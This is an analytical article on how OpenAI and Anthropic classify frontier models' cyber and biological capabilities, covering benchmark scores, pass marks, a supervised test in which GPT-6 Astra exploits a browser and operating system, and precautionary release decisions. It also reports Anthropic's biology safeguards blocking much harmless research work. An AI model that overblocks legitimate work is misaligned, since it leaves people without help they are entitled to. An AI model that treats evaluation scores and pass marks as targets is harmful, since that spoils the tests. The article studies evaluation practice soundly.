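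The single tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same gain applied to each of three successive tasks, completing all three would be 2.7 times as likely, but the interval also includes no gain. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out larger gains from current ones.

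Other evidence suggests that AI helps non-experts more on a narrower task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This is consistent with the trial, because carrying out a protocol takes several more steps than writing one.

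### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, High covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

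OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. By the time it tested Astra, models had saturated both of its automated tests for High, and it retired them. It switched to harder benchmarks, but some of these were also close to the ceiling:

| Cyber test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber (226 challenges) | 38% | 15% |
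| Sandbox Bench (22 challenges) | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a version of the benchmark with 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

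None of these scores establishes that a model is Critical. For more direct evidence, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack two well-protected targets, a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra succeeded against both. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

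The outside testing firm Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the seven challenges at the top "Elite" level, but seven failures are too few to rule out the capability, since a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 5% of the time. A single success shows that a model can do something once, so the results from OpenAI's own experts count for more. The definition requires that Astra could break into "many" systems, and it is a matter of judgement whether success on a few targets shows this.

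In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Critical means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI used four question sets for High, with pass marks based on how experts performed:

| Biology test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
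|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct, because Astra refuses some questions and we can't tell from a refusal whether it knows the answer. This gives an upper limit on its score, which is the cautious choice. Counting refusals as wrong would change Astra's result on the multiple-choice test from a pass to a fail. Its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions, and the pass mark is 48, or 80%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also a pass, but it assumes that the refused questions were no harder than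 the rest.

The two protocol tests show why failing one test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The pass marks, both set at the 80th percentile of the experts tested, were 54% for published protocols and 36.4% for unpublished ones, which suggests that experts found errors in published protocols easier to fix. Astra failed the published-protocol test, which was easier for experts, but passed the unpublished one. Different experts took the two tests, and the 7-point difference between Astra's unadjusted scores could be chance. Still, an evaluator who had used only the published protocols would have concluded that Astra was below High, contrary to the evidence from the other three tests.

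OpenAI treats Astra as High because the model passed three of the four tests for that level. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them. For Critical, it used four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra failed all four, scoring 0.40 against a pass mark of 0.60 on one and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. OpenAI says these pass marks were difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

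OpenAI makes the rule-out argument directly when explaining one of these tests. It treats poor performance at predicting experimental results as a sign that Critical capability is limited, because prediction is a more limited task than designing something new. A process with many steps also supports this argument, because a model that can't do one necessary step can't complete the process alone. But the Critical level also covers a model that helps an expert, who might be able to do the step that the model can't.

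Astra's scores on the tests for Critical were also mostly close to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the only one of these tests that OpenAI had used before, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529. Astra did improve on other biology work, reaching 83% of the published performance when SecureBio had both models rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, compared with 69% for Sol. A model can therefore make progress between High and Critical without getting measurably closer to the pass marks for Critical.

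### How Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's policy also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The main argument about Opus 5.5 is a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests. Opus 5.5 also didn't improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, and which limit how far it could replace scarce human experts. The decision on Opus 5.5 therefore depends on the decision on Mythos 5.1 being correct.

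For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used both automated tests and evaluations run by people. MCNAIR, which published an independent review of that decision, notes that it depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, several months before Mythos 5.1. Human evaluators can notice weaknesses that a fixed set of questions would miss, but they are slow and expensive, so it is tempting to judge the next model by comparing it with an earlier one.

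Comparing a new model with an earlier one is reasonable if the two have similar strengths and someone has tested the earlier one thoroughly. It becomes risky when each new model serves as the reference for the next. If five successive models each score 3 points higher than the last, each change would count as modest, but the total gain would be 15 points. Anthropic reduces this risk whenever it runs a full set of human evaluations on a new reference model.

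Anthropic has also changed the definition of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model that could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing the world's best specialists appears much harder than helping a team that already has experts. If the change made CB-2 harder to reach, it also widened the gap between the two levels, in which a model can become more dangerous without being reclassified.

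### When the tests can't decide

If a model has passed the easier test and nobody has a good harder one, a developer can treat the model as dangerous until there is evidence that it isn't. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the level that called for them. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and confirmed the classification on September 1.

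The case for precaution rests on the difference between the two possible mistakes. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience users, but a missed capability could lead to many deaths. Suppose that safeguards would prevent the harm completely. They are then worth having whenever

probability of the capability leading to harm × cost of the harm > cost of the safeguards.

If the harm would be a thousand times as great as the burden of the safeguards, the safeguards are justified when the probability that the model has the capability is above 0.1%. A test that leaves this probability at 5% therefore can't justify removing them, even though the model probably lacks the capability.

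But safeguards also hinder legitimate researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to limit false alarms. The model still refused work that could also be used to cause harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology. A reduction that large suggests that the original safeguards had blocked a lot of harmless work.

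Other critics object to the amount of judgement involved. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier model's system card, the blogger thezvi accepted that a model roughly as capable as Mythos 5 should get the same classification, but complained that Anthropic's tests of AI autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". Relying on judgement is less of an exception under Anthropic's current policy, which, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives less weight to tests that rule a capability in or out and more to an overall assessment of risk. That is a sensible response to saturated tests, but outsiders will find an overall assessment harder to check than a pass mark.

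Developers also don't apply the precautionary rule equally at every level. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the rule it had used for Opus 4, that much doubt might have been enough to treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-2. Anthropic can answer that it still applies safeguards below CB-2, and it released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological protections it uses for Fable 5. Whether those protections are strong enough depends on how close the model is to CB-2, which the available tests measure least well.
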